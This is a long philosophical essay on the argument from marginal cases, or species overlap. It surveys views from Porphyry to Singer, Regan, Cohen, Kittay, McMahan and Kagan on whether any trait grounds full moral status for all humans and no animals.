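# The argument from marginal cases and the grounds of moral status

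## What does the argument say, and what would it prove?

The argument from marginal cases concerns how humans may treat other animals. Its defenders hold that no morally relevant trait belongs to all humans and to no animals. If they are right, nobody can consistently cite a trait such as reason or language to protect every human while excluding every animal. Peter Singer and Tom Regan, two philosophers who wrote against meat-eating in the 1970s, gave the argument its place in modern ethics, though a version of it goes back to the third century. Some philosophers now prefer the name "argument from species overlap", and the word "marginal" in the older name should not be taken as a description of anyone.

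### The terms

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which gives others reasons to treat it in certain ways. If kicking a dog were wrong only because it distressed the dog's owner, the dog would have no moral status.

Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, so all who have it have it equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. This presumption normally holds even when killing one being would save several others. Most people attribute full moral status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as well as to typical adults, and rank all of them above most animals. The entry calls this the commonsense view and finds that no existing theory fully accounts for it.

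In *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality*, Dombrowski (2022) explains that a moral agent can act morally or immorally and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being with moral status, meaning that others can treat it morally well or badly. Confusing the two leads to the common but bad argument that nobody has duties to pigs because pigs have no duties. By the same reasoning, nobody would have duties to newborns, since they have no duties either.

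### A pig, an infant and an adult

Suppose someone defends killing pigs for food on the ground that pigs cannot use language. This reason has to apply generally. If lacking language makes it permissible to kill a pig, it also makes it permissible to kill anyone else who lacks language, unless some further difference matters. If one does, the person making the defense should name it.

A six-month-old infant cannot use language, yet hardly anyone concludes that people may kill it for food. The speaker can protect the infant by amending the criterion to "cannot use language and never will", though it is disputed whether potential can justify that protection. The amended criterion still excludes an adult who has no language because of a radical cognitive disability. Philosophers stipulate that such a disability is lifelong and prevents self-consciousness or practical reasoning from developing.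 It is often uncertain whether a given person fits this description, but the example requires only that some people do.

The obvious way to include all humans is to base moral status on a less demanding trait, such as the capacity to feel pain and comfort. Adults and infants have this capacity, but so do pigs. In a passage from *Animal Liberation* (1975) that Dombrowski quotes, Singer says the catch is that some animals will also have any trait that all humans share.

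The same argument applies to other traits. In *The Moral Basis of Vegetarianism*, Regan (1975) considers the capacity to reason, the capacity to choose freely, the possession of a concept of self, and combinations of the three. He objects to each that some animals may well have it and that some humans clearly lack it. The argument needs only the second objection, so no one has to show that pigs reason, which is harder to show than that some humans do not.

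### Four claims that cannot all be true

The argument is easiest to examine as a conflict among four claims, each of which many people find plausible:

1. All humans have full moral status.
2. No animals have full moral status.
3. A difference in moral status requires a morally relevant difference between the individuals concerned.
4. Every morally relevant trait is missing in some humans or present in some animals.

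Claims 1 and 2 give every human a higher moral status than every animal. Claim 3 then requires a relevant difference between each human and each animal, and claim 4 rules out the candidate differences.

Short statements of the argument leave a gap. Claim 3 concerns pairs of individuals and claim 4 concerns traits, so a defender of the usual line could say that language separates most adults from pigs while something else separates infants from pigs. To close the gap, claim 4 has to cover combined traits ("has language or will have it") as well as simple ones. Regan's formulation, as Dombrowski reports it, compares a pair of individuals instead. On this formulation, if an animal and a human both lack reason and share all other relevant characteristics, there is as much ground for crediting the animal with rights as there is for crediting the human with them. One such pair is enough for the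 contradiction.

Anyone who accepts that the claims contradict each other has to give up one of them. Singer and Regan give up claim 2. Claim 3 expresses moral individualism, the view that an individual's status depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. McMahan (2005) defends this view at length in *Our Fellow Creatures*. Carl Cohen and Eva Feder Kittay reject it. Cohen holds that a human who lacks moral capacities still belongs to a kind of being that has rights, while Kittay appeals to human relationships instead.

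### Why "being human" needs separate treatment

Being human passes the test in claim 4, since every human has this trait and no animal does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* concedes that the usual counterexamples do not work against it. Claim 4 is therefore true only if being human is not itself morally relevant. Examples about infants and pigs cannot establish this, so the argument needs it as a further premise with its own defence.

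The encyclopedia offers a thought experiment on Singer's behalf, about aliens who have no human DNA but live much as we do. It would be wrong, the encyclopedia argues, to give them lower moral status because they are not human. That seems right, but it shows only that a being can have high status without being human. A person can still hold that either rationality or humanity is sufficient for high status, and Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, finds a view of this form in the work of T. M. Scanlon.

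Horta's own objection is that an appeal to species membership begs the question, because a defender who is asked what is special about humans answers that they are human. Regan has a related worry about people who say they simply see a unique worth in human beings. He writes that he looked for this worth and could not find it, and he recalls that groups within humanity have claimed to intuit a special worth of their own. He also admits that he cannot refute the view quickly. This is a fair assessment, because although the historical record is a reason to distrust such intuitions, every theory of moral status, including those based on sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), relies on some trait that it does not derive from a further one.

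A soul that all humans and no animals possess would also pass the formal test. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, Horta (2014) sets such criteria aside because nobody can check whether anyone meets them. The paper therefore concludes only that no defence of human priority succeeds if it relies on testable criteria that do more than restate species membership. The overlap alone puts little pressure on someone who has independent religious grounds for believing in such a soul.

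### From Porphyry to Narveson

The earliest version Dombrowski knows of is in Porphyry's *On Abstinence*, a third-century work addressed to Firmus Castricius, a fellow student who had gone back to eating meat. The Stoics held that justice extends only to rational beings. Porphyry replies that many humans live by sensation alone, without intellect or reason, and that it is absurd to extend justice to them but not to the ox that ploughs. Plants are different, he says, because nothing can hurt them.

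Scholars disagree about how much of this Porphyry believed. In his logical works he denies that animals are rational, but elsewhere in *On Abstinence* he seems to say that they are. G. Fay Edwards reads this as a debating move, meant to refute the Stoics from their own premises. Dombrowski answers that the overlap argument is in the text whether or not it was Porphyry's settled view, and that it does not depend on animals being rational.

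Singer used the argument to support equal consideration of interests, the principle that like interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. The principle does not require treating everyone the same, and it does not by itself forbid killing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Singer thinks that only a being that can conceive of itself as existing in the future has an interest in continuing to live. Painlessly killing an animal without that ability might then be permissible if another animal with an equally good life replaced it, though he doubts that actual farming meets these conditions. As a utilitarian, Singer adds the pig's interests and the human's into the same total, which does not give the pig the near-inviolability that full moral status usually means.

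In his 1975 essay, Regan looks for the most plausible ground on which all humans could have an equal right to life, and he settles on interests. Humans have desires and goals, and satisfying them is as good in one person's life as in another's. Animals have desires and goals too, so the same ground covers them. But Regan is unsure that the argument from interests would survive scrutiny, and he says he has not argued that either humans or animals have natural rights. He concludes only that if these humans have a right to life, so do some animals.

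Ten years later, the argument appeared without the condition. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) describes himself as an advocate of animal rights and calls for the total abolition of animal use in science. The philosopher Nathan Nobis summarises the underlying theory as the view that "subjects of lives", roughly conscious beings with a welfare of their own, have a right to respectful treatment. Part of the support for the theory, on his summary, is that it explains why so wide a range of humans have rights. This is the categorical version of the argument, which holds that these humans do have rights and therefore the animals do too.

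A critic can accept the conditional version and still deny that the humans in question have rights. The categorical version rules out that response, but its defender must show that these humans do have rights, and here Regan relies heavily on a conviction most people already hold. Already in 1975, he also replied to critics who reject natural rights altogether. They still think it wrong to kill people painlessly for the pleasure it brings to others, so they must explain why the same practice is acceptable with animals.

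Jan Narveson, a sceptic, named the argument in *Animal Rights* (1977), a review of *Animal Liberation* and an anthology edited by Regan and Singer. He begins by conceding that the usual excuses for eating animals are poor, since people call animals stupid but do not think it all right to eat stupid people. He grants that Singer and Regan have a strong case, and hopes that his resistance to it comes from more than a liking for steak. In the Polish translation, *Czy zwierzętom przysługują prawa?* (1980), he explains the name by saying that the argument applies general moral principles to untypical cases of humanity.

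On killing, Narveson suggests that a being that can make plans has a future to lose, while one that cannot may have a right not to suffer without having a right to live. This is a reasonable view of pigs, if pigs cannot plan, but it applies equally to a human adult who cannot plan, which raises the original difficulty again. In his fuller answer, Narveson appeals to agreements among self-interested agents.

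### Horta's case for a new name

One of Horta's two objections to the phrase "marginal cases" is that it suggests humanity has a centre and margins, with certain abilities determining how close each person is to the centre. The argument depends on humans who lack those abilities being as human as anyone else, since otherwise they would not be counterexamples to a claim about all humans. Dombrowski adds the qualification that these people seem marginal only once somebody has made rationality the standard, so the word describes a consequence of the view under attack. He is content with either name for the argument.

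Horta's second ground, which has more philosophical substance, is that talk of marginal cases directs attention to abilities and so hides the fact that the same reasoning applies to criteria based on relationships. Bonds of sympathy or solidarity cannot justify favouring all humans, Horta argues, because many people feel no such bond with the rest of humanity, some have nobody who cares about them, and some are closer to an animal than to any person. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics makes a similar argument about power in *The argument from species overlap*. It points out that people living in slavery cannot hit back, so respect among humans cannot rest on everyone's ability to do so.

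The argument is effective against appeals to relationships that people actually have. It is much less effective against appeals to a relationship that every human has simply by being human, such as shared membership of the species, which raises the question about relevance again. Horta credits the argument's new name to Miller, who used it in 2002.

### Raising animals or lowering humans

Even if we accept the whole argument, a choice remains. In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba describe a dilemma for anyone who bases human moral status on rationality. They must either accept that people may treat nonrational humans as they now treat animals, or stop citing rationality as the basis. Singer and Regan expect everyone to find the first option intolerable, but it is consistent with the argument's four claims.

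The philosopher R. G. Frey takes that option, giving up claim 1 and accepting that some humans have a lower standing than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for denying that all humans have direct moral status, and describes how a defender can make this denial look less drastic. The defender can argue that infants have the potential for reason, so perhaps they are not hard cases, and that people with dementia once had desires and plans that may still count. Few people remain after these exclusions, and the defender then says that it is not so shocking if those few lack direct status. The encyclopedia replies that a severely disabled infant can feel pain, which most people take to be a reason not to hurt it.

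Another worry is where lowering some humans' moral status would end. Reasoning ability comes in degrees, and Singer asks why, if it determines status, the cleverest people should not outrank everyone else. A defender can answer that everyone above a threshold counts equally, but then has to explain why the threshold sits where it does.

Others give up claim 1 and try to keep its practical benefits. Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies*, calls what they offer "honorary" consideration. H. J. McCloskey thought it might be useful to credit rights to everyone born of human parents, though he insisted that doing so was a lie or a mistake. Peter Carruthers feared a slippery slope, since no sharp line divides rational agents from other humans, and mistreatment of the second group could spread to the first. David DeGrazia replies that even in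 a hypothetical society that could judge everyone's capacities accurately, and so avoid this danger, using people with limited capacities as resources would still be wrong. If DeGrazia is right, Carruthers protects these people for the wrong reason. In any case, he protects them for the sake of others, which by definition gives them no moral status.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the implications for disabled people as a kind of "blowback" from the debates on animals and abortion, and reports that some critics find the comparison with animals unnecessary and offensive.

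McMahan argues that the moral status we give animals and the status we give humans with radical cognitive disabilities should converge. People should treat animals far better than they do and accept that these humans' status is somewhat lower than they have supposed, with the larger change being the one for animals. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, he concludes that no moral reason supports treating animals less well than humans whose capacities and potential are no higher. This comparison leaves open how well either should be treated, and the overlap argument alone can establish little more. To conclude that animals should be raised to the humans' level, one has to hold that level fixed, which depends more on the conviction that these humans have full status than on the argument's logic.

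### From overlap to sentience

Many who accept the argument conclude that sentience is what matters. Animal Ethics presents the choice as between a criterion that excludes many humans and the view that sentience is enough for full respect. Other criteria are possible, such as Regan's requirement that a being have desires and goals, which might exclude some creatures that feel pain and do little else. Giving up claim 2 requires only that *some* animals have full status, so the argument could show that pigs have it without showing whether clams do.

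Sentience does not cover every human either. Infants born without the higher brain cannot have experiences, and the commonsense view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, takes no settled position on humans incapable of consciousness. If claim 1 means all humans, sentience fails the same test as language. Most defenders of the argument would sensibly restrict claim 1 to humans who can have experiences, but that restriction already favours sentience.

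Horta has a separate argument for sentience, the argument from relevance. Animal Ethics sets it out in steps in *The argument from relevance*. Decisions should rest on what is relevant to their effects. Respecting someone means considering how a decision may harm or benefit them. The relevant factor is whether they can fare better or worse, and only sentient beings can. So we should respect sentient beings. Language and friendship affect *how* someone can be harmed (a person with friends can lose them), but not *whether* they can be. Ignoring this distinction would be like giving people driving licences because they are unemployed and unemployment benefit because they can drive.

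The argument from relevance does not need any overlap between species. If every human were a fluent, rational adult, the argument from marginal cases would have no examples, but this one would be unaffected. Its weak point is the second step. A Kantian, who thinks respect is owed to a being's capacity to govern itself, will say that this step assumes what it should prove. Horta acknowledges that the reasoning is conditional on the premise that moral relevance depends on whatever makes a being able to fare well or badly, which he expects many people to accept.

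Even for those who accept it, the argument settles only who counts morally, not how much. Someone can agree that a pig's suffering matters for the pig's own sake and still hold that killing a human, whatever that human's abilities, is far worse than killing a pig. To defend this view, they need to identify something that the infant and the disabled adult have and the pig lacks.

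## Can potential or membership of a rational kind separate all humans from all animals?

An infant will probably learn to reason and a pig will not, so potential is the natural first candidate for the difference between them. But potential does not separate the pig from an adult whose disability prevents reason from ever developing. Philosophers who want to include that adult have appealed to membership of a rational kind and, more recently, to genes and to the idea that the adult could have developed reason.

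### Potential

On the potential view, a being has full moral status if it has sophisticated mental capacities or can develop them while remaining the same individual. Replacing a pig's brain with a human one would therefore not show that the pig had potential. The view covers most infants and excludes most animals without mentioning species. It also covers most early fetuses, so anyone who uses it to separate infants from pigs also takes a position on abortion. David Boonin, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, avoids this by requiring both a future like ours and conscious desires that the being can satisfy only by staying alive. A two-year-old who wants avocado tomorrow meets both conditions, but an early fetus meets only the first.

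The best-known objection to the argument from potential comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. He argues that a being with the potential for reason does not yet have the rights that go with reason, just as a potential president of the United States has no right to command the armed forces. Some philosophers dispute the comparison with a political office, but the same point can be made about a small child, who is a potential adult but does not yet have an adult's right to own property or to watch whatever they like on television.

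But potential does affect how people treat one another. Schools give extra lessons to children who could become fine musicians. Adults also act as trustees for a child's future. If they leave a child without the education a voter needs, they wrong that child in a way that nobody wrongs a dog. Killing the child would destroy the same future, so perhaps a trustee's duties rule that out too.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks potential counts for nothing, but it does not yet give the infant an adult's status. We can have a duty to prepare a six-year-old to vote without having a duty to let her vote at six. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitive disability points out, the importance of potential does not follow directly from the importance of the capacity it leads to. If potential matters, then, it has to matter in its own right. It might also matter without affecting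 status. Elizabeth Harman suggests that a baby's future gives people a stronger reason not to harm the baby than they have not to harm a cat, and this could be true even if the two have equal status.

Even if the view succeeds for infants, it leaves out other humans. If a being's potential is what it will become in the ordinary course of events, infants with a fatal illness lack the potential for reason. A defender can appeal to the past capacities of people with advanced dementia, though it is unclear how these would confer status now. The most serious gap concerns people born with radical cognitive disabilities. A defender could extend potential to include what they would have become in different circumstances. But if the circumstances can differ enough, every living thing has the potential for reason, including pigs, and the view no longer separates humans from animals.

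### Cohen's appeal to kind

*The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (Cohen, 1986), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defends animal experiments on the basis of what a right is. Cohen defines rights as claims, or potential claims, that members of a community of moral agents can make against one another. To hold rights, he argues, one must be able to grasp rules of duty that bind everyone, oneself included, and to see that one's own interest may conflict with what is just. Without appealing to potential, he concludes that humans have rights and animals do not, because only humans have these abilities.

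Cohen denies that animals have rights, but he thinks humans have many obligations to them, including a duty to treat them humanely. He writes that his dog has no right to daily exercise, but that he is obliged to provide it. On his view, a pig could therefore have some moral status, but it would lack the protection against being used that he reserves for humans.

Cohen anticipates the objection that many humans cannot grasp rules of duty either. He answers that "the issue is one of kind." The capacity for moral judgment, he argues, is not a test to give people one by one, and a disability does not exclude anyone from the moral community. He rejects moral individualism for this reason.

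Cohen applies his condition for having rights differently to animals and to disabled humans. When he denies rights to animals, his premise is that the *holders* of rights must have the capacity for moral judgment, which reads as a condition on each holder. When he turns to disabled humans, he applies the condition to the kind. Many humans fail the condition if it applies to each holder, but if it applies to the kind, he needs to explain why the capacities of a kind should give rights to a member who lacks them. His examples make this problem look smaller than it is. He mentions the brain-damaged, the comatose and the senile, many of whom once had moral capacities, and adds: "What humans retain when disabled, animals have never had." A person with a radical cognitive disability from birth has never had those capacities, so they can retain only membership of the kind. Huth (2020), in *How to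 Recognize Animals’ Vulnerability*, reconstructs Cohen's argument with a premise that such people potentially share moral agency, but that would bring back the gaps in the potential view.

The libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan tries to supply the missing reason in *Revisiting Animal "Rights"* (2007). He holds that the definition of a living kind describes its mature and healthy members and is true only "for the most part". A pheasant that loses its wings is still a pheasant, and a broken chair is still furniture. Likewise, he argues, humans are by definition moral agents, and someone who is asleep or brain-damaged still falls under the definition. He thinks it is rational to classify impaired people with everyone else when deciding what rights they have.

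Defenders of the argument from marginal cases accept that impaired humans are still human, just as a broken chair is still a chair. But Machan needs the analogy to support a claim about how impaired humans should be treated, and it gives him little support, because people don't treat a broken chair like a working one. He partly concedes this when he allows "certain modifications" in how people treat the impaired, as they already make for children. He would need to explain why these modifications never extend to the right to life.

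Graham and Nobis (2006), in *Putting Humans First?*, had already raised two objections to Machan's earlier book. They argued first that infants are not abnormal humans, since every adult was once an infant. Second, people do not usually judge an exceptional individual by what is normal for the species. Normal humans are not serial killers, but nobody would decide how to regard the murderer Ted Bundy by considering only normal humans. Machan also credits every conscious human in the book with "volitional consciousness", and so with some moral agency. Graham and Nobis reply that if a newborn who makes no decisions has volitional consciousness, the term means little more than being human and awake.

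### Chimpanzees and Superchimps

James Rachels, an American philosopher who defended moral individualism, imagined a chimpanzee who learns to read and speak English and wants to attend university classes. It would be absurd to turn him away on the ground that chimpanzees normally cannot read, because this one can.

A defender of the kind argument can accommodate this case by granting full status to any being that either has the capacities itself or belongs to a kind that has them. The chimpanzee qualifies in the first way and the disabled human in the second. The amended view also avoids favouring humans as such, because if dolphins turned out to be a rational species, every dolphin would qualify, including any that could not reason. This is the best version of the view, but it leaves unexplained why belonging to a rational kind should give a being full status when belonging to a non-rational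 kind does not rule it out.

McMahan uses an example to challenge the appeal to membership of a rational kind. Suppose scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they can reason as well as humans do, and these Superchimps multiply until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The typical chimpanzee is now rational. If moral status follows from what is normal for the species, the ordinary chimpanzees have gained full status, although nothing about them has changed.

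Defenders answer that a species norm describes what is characteristic of a species, not a statistical average, so the human norm would stay the same even if most or all humans ceased to be self-conscious. By the same reasoning, a population boom among Superchimps would not change what it is to be a chimpanzee. This answers the original example, but not a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the variant, the Superchimps have become a separate species, and one of them is born with a disability that leaves it with exactly the abilities of an ordinary chimpanzee. The species-norm view gives this Superchimp full moral status and denies it to the ordinary chimpanzee, although the two animals differ only in how they are classified.

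The appeal to a non-statistical norm also raises the question of when a norm can change. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) imagines that gene editing splits humanity into two groups that can no longer interbreed. By coincidence, the whole next generation of the first group is born with a severe, heritable cognitive disability, as are a few members of the second. It is hard to believe that the disabled members of the two groups differ in status. A defender can reply that both groups keep the old human norm, which is plausible for the first generation. But after ten thousand more generations, it would be odd to say that the first group is still characteristically rational. At some point its norm changes, and on this view the status of the group's newborns then drops, even though they are just like the newborns of the previous generation.

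Any individual belongs to many kinds. A woman with a radical cognitive disability is a human being, a primate, a mammal, and one of the beings that will never reason. Lloyd asks why species should be the grouping that counts, particularly as biologists define species in several ways. One answer is that species sets the standard for how well a life has gone, so that being unable to speak is a misfortune for a human but not for a pig. This answer has some force, but misfortune is ordinarily a reason to help someone, and it takes further argument to show that it is also a reason for higher status.

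### Genes and near misses

Two more recent proposals include the same people without relying on the kind. Liao (2010), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, suggests that having the genetic basis for moral agency is sufficient for having rights. A person can carry the relevant genes even if other genes, or something in the environment, prevented them from having their usual effect. Someone with a radical cognitive disability may therefore have the basis for moral agency even if they never had a realistic prospect of becoming an agent. The proposal differs from an appeal to potential because the individual already has the genes. Liao maintains that the account is not speciesist, since a member of another species could in principle have such a basis.

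Nearly every human embryo has this basis too. Liao's account therefore gives embryos full moral status from very early on, and anyone who accepts it and wants to permit abortion must appeal to a woman's right to stop supporting the embryo with her body. Many people will reject the account for this reason. It is also hard to say which genomes contain the basis for agency, especially when the cause of the disability is genetic.

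Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, objects that Liao's account grants moral status to some who may not deserve it and excludes some who arguably do. He recommends a view closer to traditional speciesism. He also objects that the genetic basis for agency has only instrumental value. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, rejects these criticisms, but the last one is hard to answer. If the genes matter because of the agency they make possible, it is unclear why they should matter just as much in someone who will never develop it.

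Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, appeals instead to what an individual *could have been*. He calls someone who could have been a person, meaning a rational and self-conscious being, a "modal person". Modal personhood comes in degrees, depending on how much would have had to be different. As Lloyd explains, someone who suffered brain damage in the womb is a strong modal person, since she would have developed normally without the accident. Someone with a genetic condition could have been a person if her genome had been slightly different. (This assumes that she could have existed with a different genome, which some philosophers deny.) A dog's modal personhood is very weak, because it could have been a person only in a world very unlike this one. The view also gives a better answer in the divided humanity case, because the disabled members of both groups could easily have been persons.

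In the version Lloyd discusses, Kagan concludes that people with severe cognitive disabilities have a moral status closer to that of typical humans than to that of animals such as dogs. This falls short of the equal status that most people believe all humans have.

David DeGrazia asks Kagan why bad luck should confer moral status. Even if these people are victims of misfortune, it still seems strange to treat moral status as "a consolation prize for a near miss", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase.

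Lloyd constructs an answer on Kagan's behalf, that bad luck should not be able to deprive anyone of the status she would otherwise have had, but argues that it fails. He compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before her birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first came much closer to being rich, but nobody thinks she has a stronger claim to help. Closeness to a better outcome seems to matter mainly because near misses are painful to think about, and a person with a radical cognitive disability may have no such thoughts. The answer also treats luck unevenly. If a freak mutation gave a dog human intelligence, Kagan would want to give it the status that goes with its abilities. Good luck could then raise status, even though the answer says bad luck cannot lower it.

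Enhancement is a problem here as well. Lloyd imagines a therapy that makes most dogs cleverer, and a dog called Rover who misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. Rover could easily have been a "superdog", so his status rises because of what happened to other dogs. McMahan's Superchimps case was an objection to species norms because it led to a very similar result.

Lloyd thinks anyone who ranks humans above animals faces a general dilemma. Theories that base moral status on actual capacities give some disabled humans a lower status. Theories that avoid this result rely on facts so remote from a being's actual capacities that it is mysterious why they would matter. He thinks humans and almost all animals have the same status, though human interests are often greater.

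### Why should a small difference matter so much?

Even a theory based on the right capacity would have to set a threshold for how much of it is enough. A 2025 paper, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, distinguishes two objections to any such threshold. The arbitrariness objection is that nothing justifies setting it at one degree of the capacity rather than a slightly lower one. The variations objection, a general form of Singer's question about the cleverest people, is that it is odd for differences in capacity to matter a great deal below the threshold but not at all above it.

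John Rawls answered the second complaint by arguing that some properties work like being inside a circle. Points near the edge are no less inside than points at the centre, and people who have at least the required minimum capacity for a sense of justice are equals in the same way. This describes equality among people above the minimum but doesn't specify where the minimum should be.

Many philosophers answer the first complaint by saying that the line is vague rather than arbitrary, and that vagueness is harmless. People don't become mature enough to vote at an exact age, but three is clearly too young and thirty is clearly old enough. The 2025 paper gives two answers. First, a vague zone has its own edges, and nothing justifies their exact placement either. Second, vagueness is tolerable when little depends on it, as when parents tell children to come in when it gets dark, but here the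 protection of a life may depend on it. A sharp line would be acceptable if something explained it, as physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature. But no law of nature fixes the amount of reasoning ability that moral status requires, and a social convention could set it anywhere.

Kagan would drop the threshold and give some standing to any being with any autonomy, with stronger rights for those who have more. Applied consistently, this gives more intelligent or more self-governing humans stronger rights than others. The alternative is to give equal status to every being with any autonomy, including a creature described by Richard Arneson that makes a simple choice about lunch once a decade, three times in its life.

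The paper itself proposes keeping a line but making less depend on it. Beings just above the line may have a somewhat higher status than beings just below it, but a large difference in status requires a large difference in capacity. Suppose a capacity runs from 0 to 10, with the line at 5. A dolphin has it to degree 4, a three-year-old child to degree 6 and an adult to degree 10. Since there is no good reason to put the line at 5 rather than at 4, the child's interests should not count for much more than the dolphin's, perhaps twice as much. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's interests cannot count for much more than the dolphin's either. The paper concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals, and that we should give up the second claim.

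These numbers are stipulated, and dolphins may really be far below three-year-olds. Even then, there would be no gap in which to draw the line, because children acquire these capacities gradually. McMahan has argued that because development can stop at any stage, some people very likely remain at each stage for life, so some humans will be just below the line wherever it falls.

Cohen's view fares better here than views that rely on an individual's own capacities, because being human, unlike reasoning, is not a matter of degree. The 2025 paper argues that its objection also applies to all-or-nothing properties, because they rest on sets of simpler properties and someone must say which sets suffice. This part is less persuasive, since it comes close to asking which property matters, which the paper had set aside as a separate question. Species membership does give a fairly clear line. Its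 weakness, as the disabled Superchimp case shows, is that two beings can be alike in every capacity and still fall on opposite sides of that line.

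## Can agreements, relationships or shared humanity justify the line?

Two beings with the same abilities can differ in who their parents are, who loves them and what other people have agreed about them. Moral individualists deny that such facts affect a being's moral status. Most philosophers who disagree appeal to care or a sense of shared humanity, but the simplest alternative treats morality as a bargain.

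### A bargain among egoists

Narveson asks which morality a rational egoist would accept. Such a person aims only to satisfy their own desires, whatever these are. They do better among people who don't rob or kill, and can expect this restraint from others only by accepting the same limits. On this view, morality is a set of long-term commitments that each person keeps as long as others do. A pig cannot claim a right under this bargain, threaten us if we ignore the claim, or offer restraint in return. Egoists therefore have no reason to include pigs, although Narveson accepts that pigs suffer.

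Infants cannot bargain either, but Narveson thinks the bargainers have reasons to cover them. Nearly all parents want their own children protected and would gain nothing from being free to harm other people's. Everyone also benefits if other people's children don't grow up to be criminals. The bargainers have reasons to cover people with cognitive disabilities too, because any bargainer might develop such a disability and many people who have one have relatives who care about them.

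These reasons do not cover everyone, because nobody who is already bargaining can become a person cognitively disabled from birth. Regan therefore proposed a narrower rule that would suit egoists just as well. It protects everyone who has ever been able to make agreements, and anyone cognitively disabled from birth whom at least one egoist cares about. Under this rule, an orphan born with a radical cognitive disability whom no egoist cares about would have no more protection than a pig.

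The philosopher Dale Jamieson first offers egoists a reply to Regan. In *Egoizm i prawa zwierząt* (1980), the Polish version of his paper, he imagines a society that lets laboratories experiment on disabled people nobody cares about. Kidnappers would sell other people's relatives to the laboratories with forged consent papers. Because it would be hard to tell who was really unloved, egoists might find it safest to protect every human.

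But this protection lasts only as long as people's desires and beliefs stay as they are. If a society came to see cognitive disability as a stain on the species, its egoists could withdraw the protection without doing anything wrong by their own theory. Jamieson notes that such views were common in Germany only a few decades before he wrote. The English version, *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights* (1981), concludes that "principled indifference" to animals brings with it the possibility of the same indifference to some humans.

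A committed egoist could accept that consequence, but Narveson is hesitant. He calls the theory not very pleasant and says that if we need it to save our attachment to filet mignon, we have all the more reason to give up filet mignon. Like Carruthers's slippery-slope argument, the bargain protects infants only for the sake of others, so it gives them no moral status.

### Being someone's child

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who has a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, bases her account on care. Everyone who survived infancy was looked after by somebody, so everyone is, in her phrase, some mother's child. Parents who care for a child treat the child as mattering for the child's own sake. Kittay argues that other people have to recognise the child's worth too, because parents cannot care for a child properly in a society that regards the child as less than a person.

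Horta's point that many people have nobody who cares about them looks like a problem for this view. Kittay (2021), in *Why Human Difference is Critical to a Conception of Moral Standing*, avoids it by holding that anyone who has two human parents and is born able to live has full moral status. Orphans meet this condition too. But Kittay claims only that such a birth is sufficient for full status, so her account supports the claim that all humans have it without ruling out that some animals have it on other grounds.

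Kittay also rejects the comparisons between disabled people and animals on which the argument from marginal cases relies. One of her exchanges with Singer concerned Ashley, an American girl with severe intellectual disabilities whose parents chose hormone treatment and surgery to keep her body small. Singer observed that people find dignity in humans who will always have the mental age of an infant but not in dogs or cats, whose minds are more advanced. In their reply, *Whose Convenience?*, Kittay and Jeffrey Kittay object that making rationality the criterion for dignity creates a "single yardstick" for lining up all the world's creatures.

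Kittay's objection is partly about what anyone can know. In passages quoted in McMahan's *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, she doubts that we can say with any certainty that any individual human has the cognitive capacities of an animal, and she is not sure what the comparison means. She points out that some people with severe cognitive disabilities unmistakably enjoy music.

Singer and McMahan faced similar doubts at a 2008 conference with disability scholars. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) records a challenge to Singer over a passage he wrote about raising a child with Down syndrome. The challenge bears on how far we should trust philosophers' impressions of what disabled people can do. It does not affect the argument's logic, because people with Down syndrome do not generally fit the philosophers' definition of radical cognitive disability.

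McMahan answers Kittay's doubt by comparing a seven-month-old fetus that has just become conscious with an adult chimpanzee. The chimpanzee has some self-consciousness, some grasp of signs, some social life and some ability to reason about means and ends, while the fetus has none of these. Within a few years the child will gradually surpass the chimpanzee in all of them. But if a genetic defect or an injury permanently stopped the brain's development at seven months, the resulting person would have lower capacities than the chimpanzee for life. McMahan also says that if no animal can appreciate music, people who can may fall outside his definition. Kittay would then have to explain why appreciating music raises a being's moral status.

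This makes it very likely that some people fit the description, which is all the argument from marginal cases needs. It does not show which people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses how easily tests miss unusual and nonverbal forms of thought, so Kittay's doubt is still a good reason not to confidently place any actual person in the category.

### What would Martians owe us?

McMahan accepts that relationships create moral reasons. A father has reasons to help his daughter that strangers lack. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. But high moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone, including people with no connection to the individual.

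In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan illustrates the difference by imagining Martians who are moral agents. If the kind argument were sound, the Martians would have to respect a person with a radical cognitive disability as much as they respect any other human. But if that person's claim to better treatment than an animal depends on a relationship with other humans, the Martians, who are outside that relationship, could treat the person as they may treat an animal with similar abilities. Their only further reason for restraint would be indirect, like a visitor's reason not to harm a family's cat.

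The Martian example also applies to Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. People with radical cognitive disabilities cannot weigh principles, but Scanlon thinks the "tie of birth" gives us good reason to treat them as human. Martians have no tie of birth to any human, so this reason would not apply to them.

McMahan admits that this makes no difference in practice, because the only moral agents we know of are human. A defender could also say that moral status is only a standing that humans have with one another. Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends a view of this kind. On his view, *we* have special reasons for concern about our fellow humans, which do not extend to other animals, and humans hold rights against *us* that animals lack.

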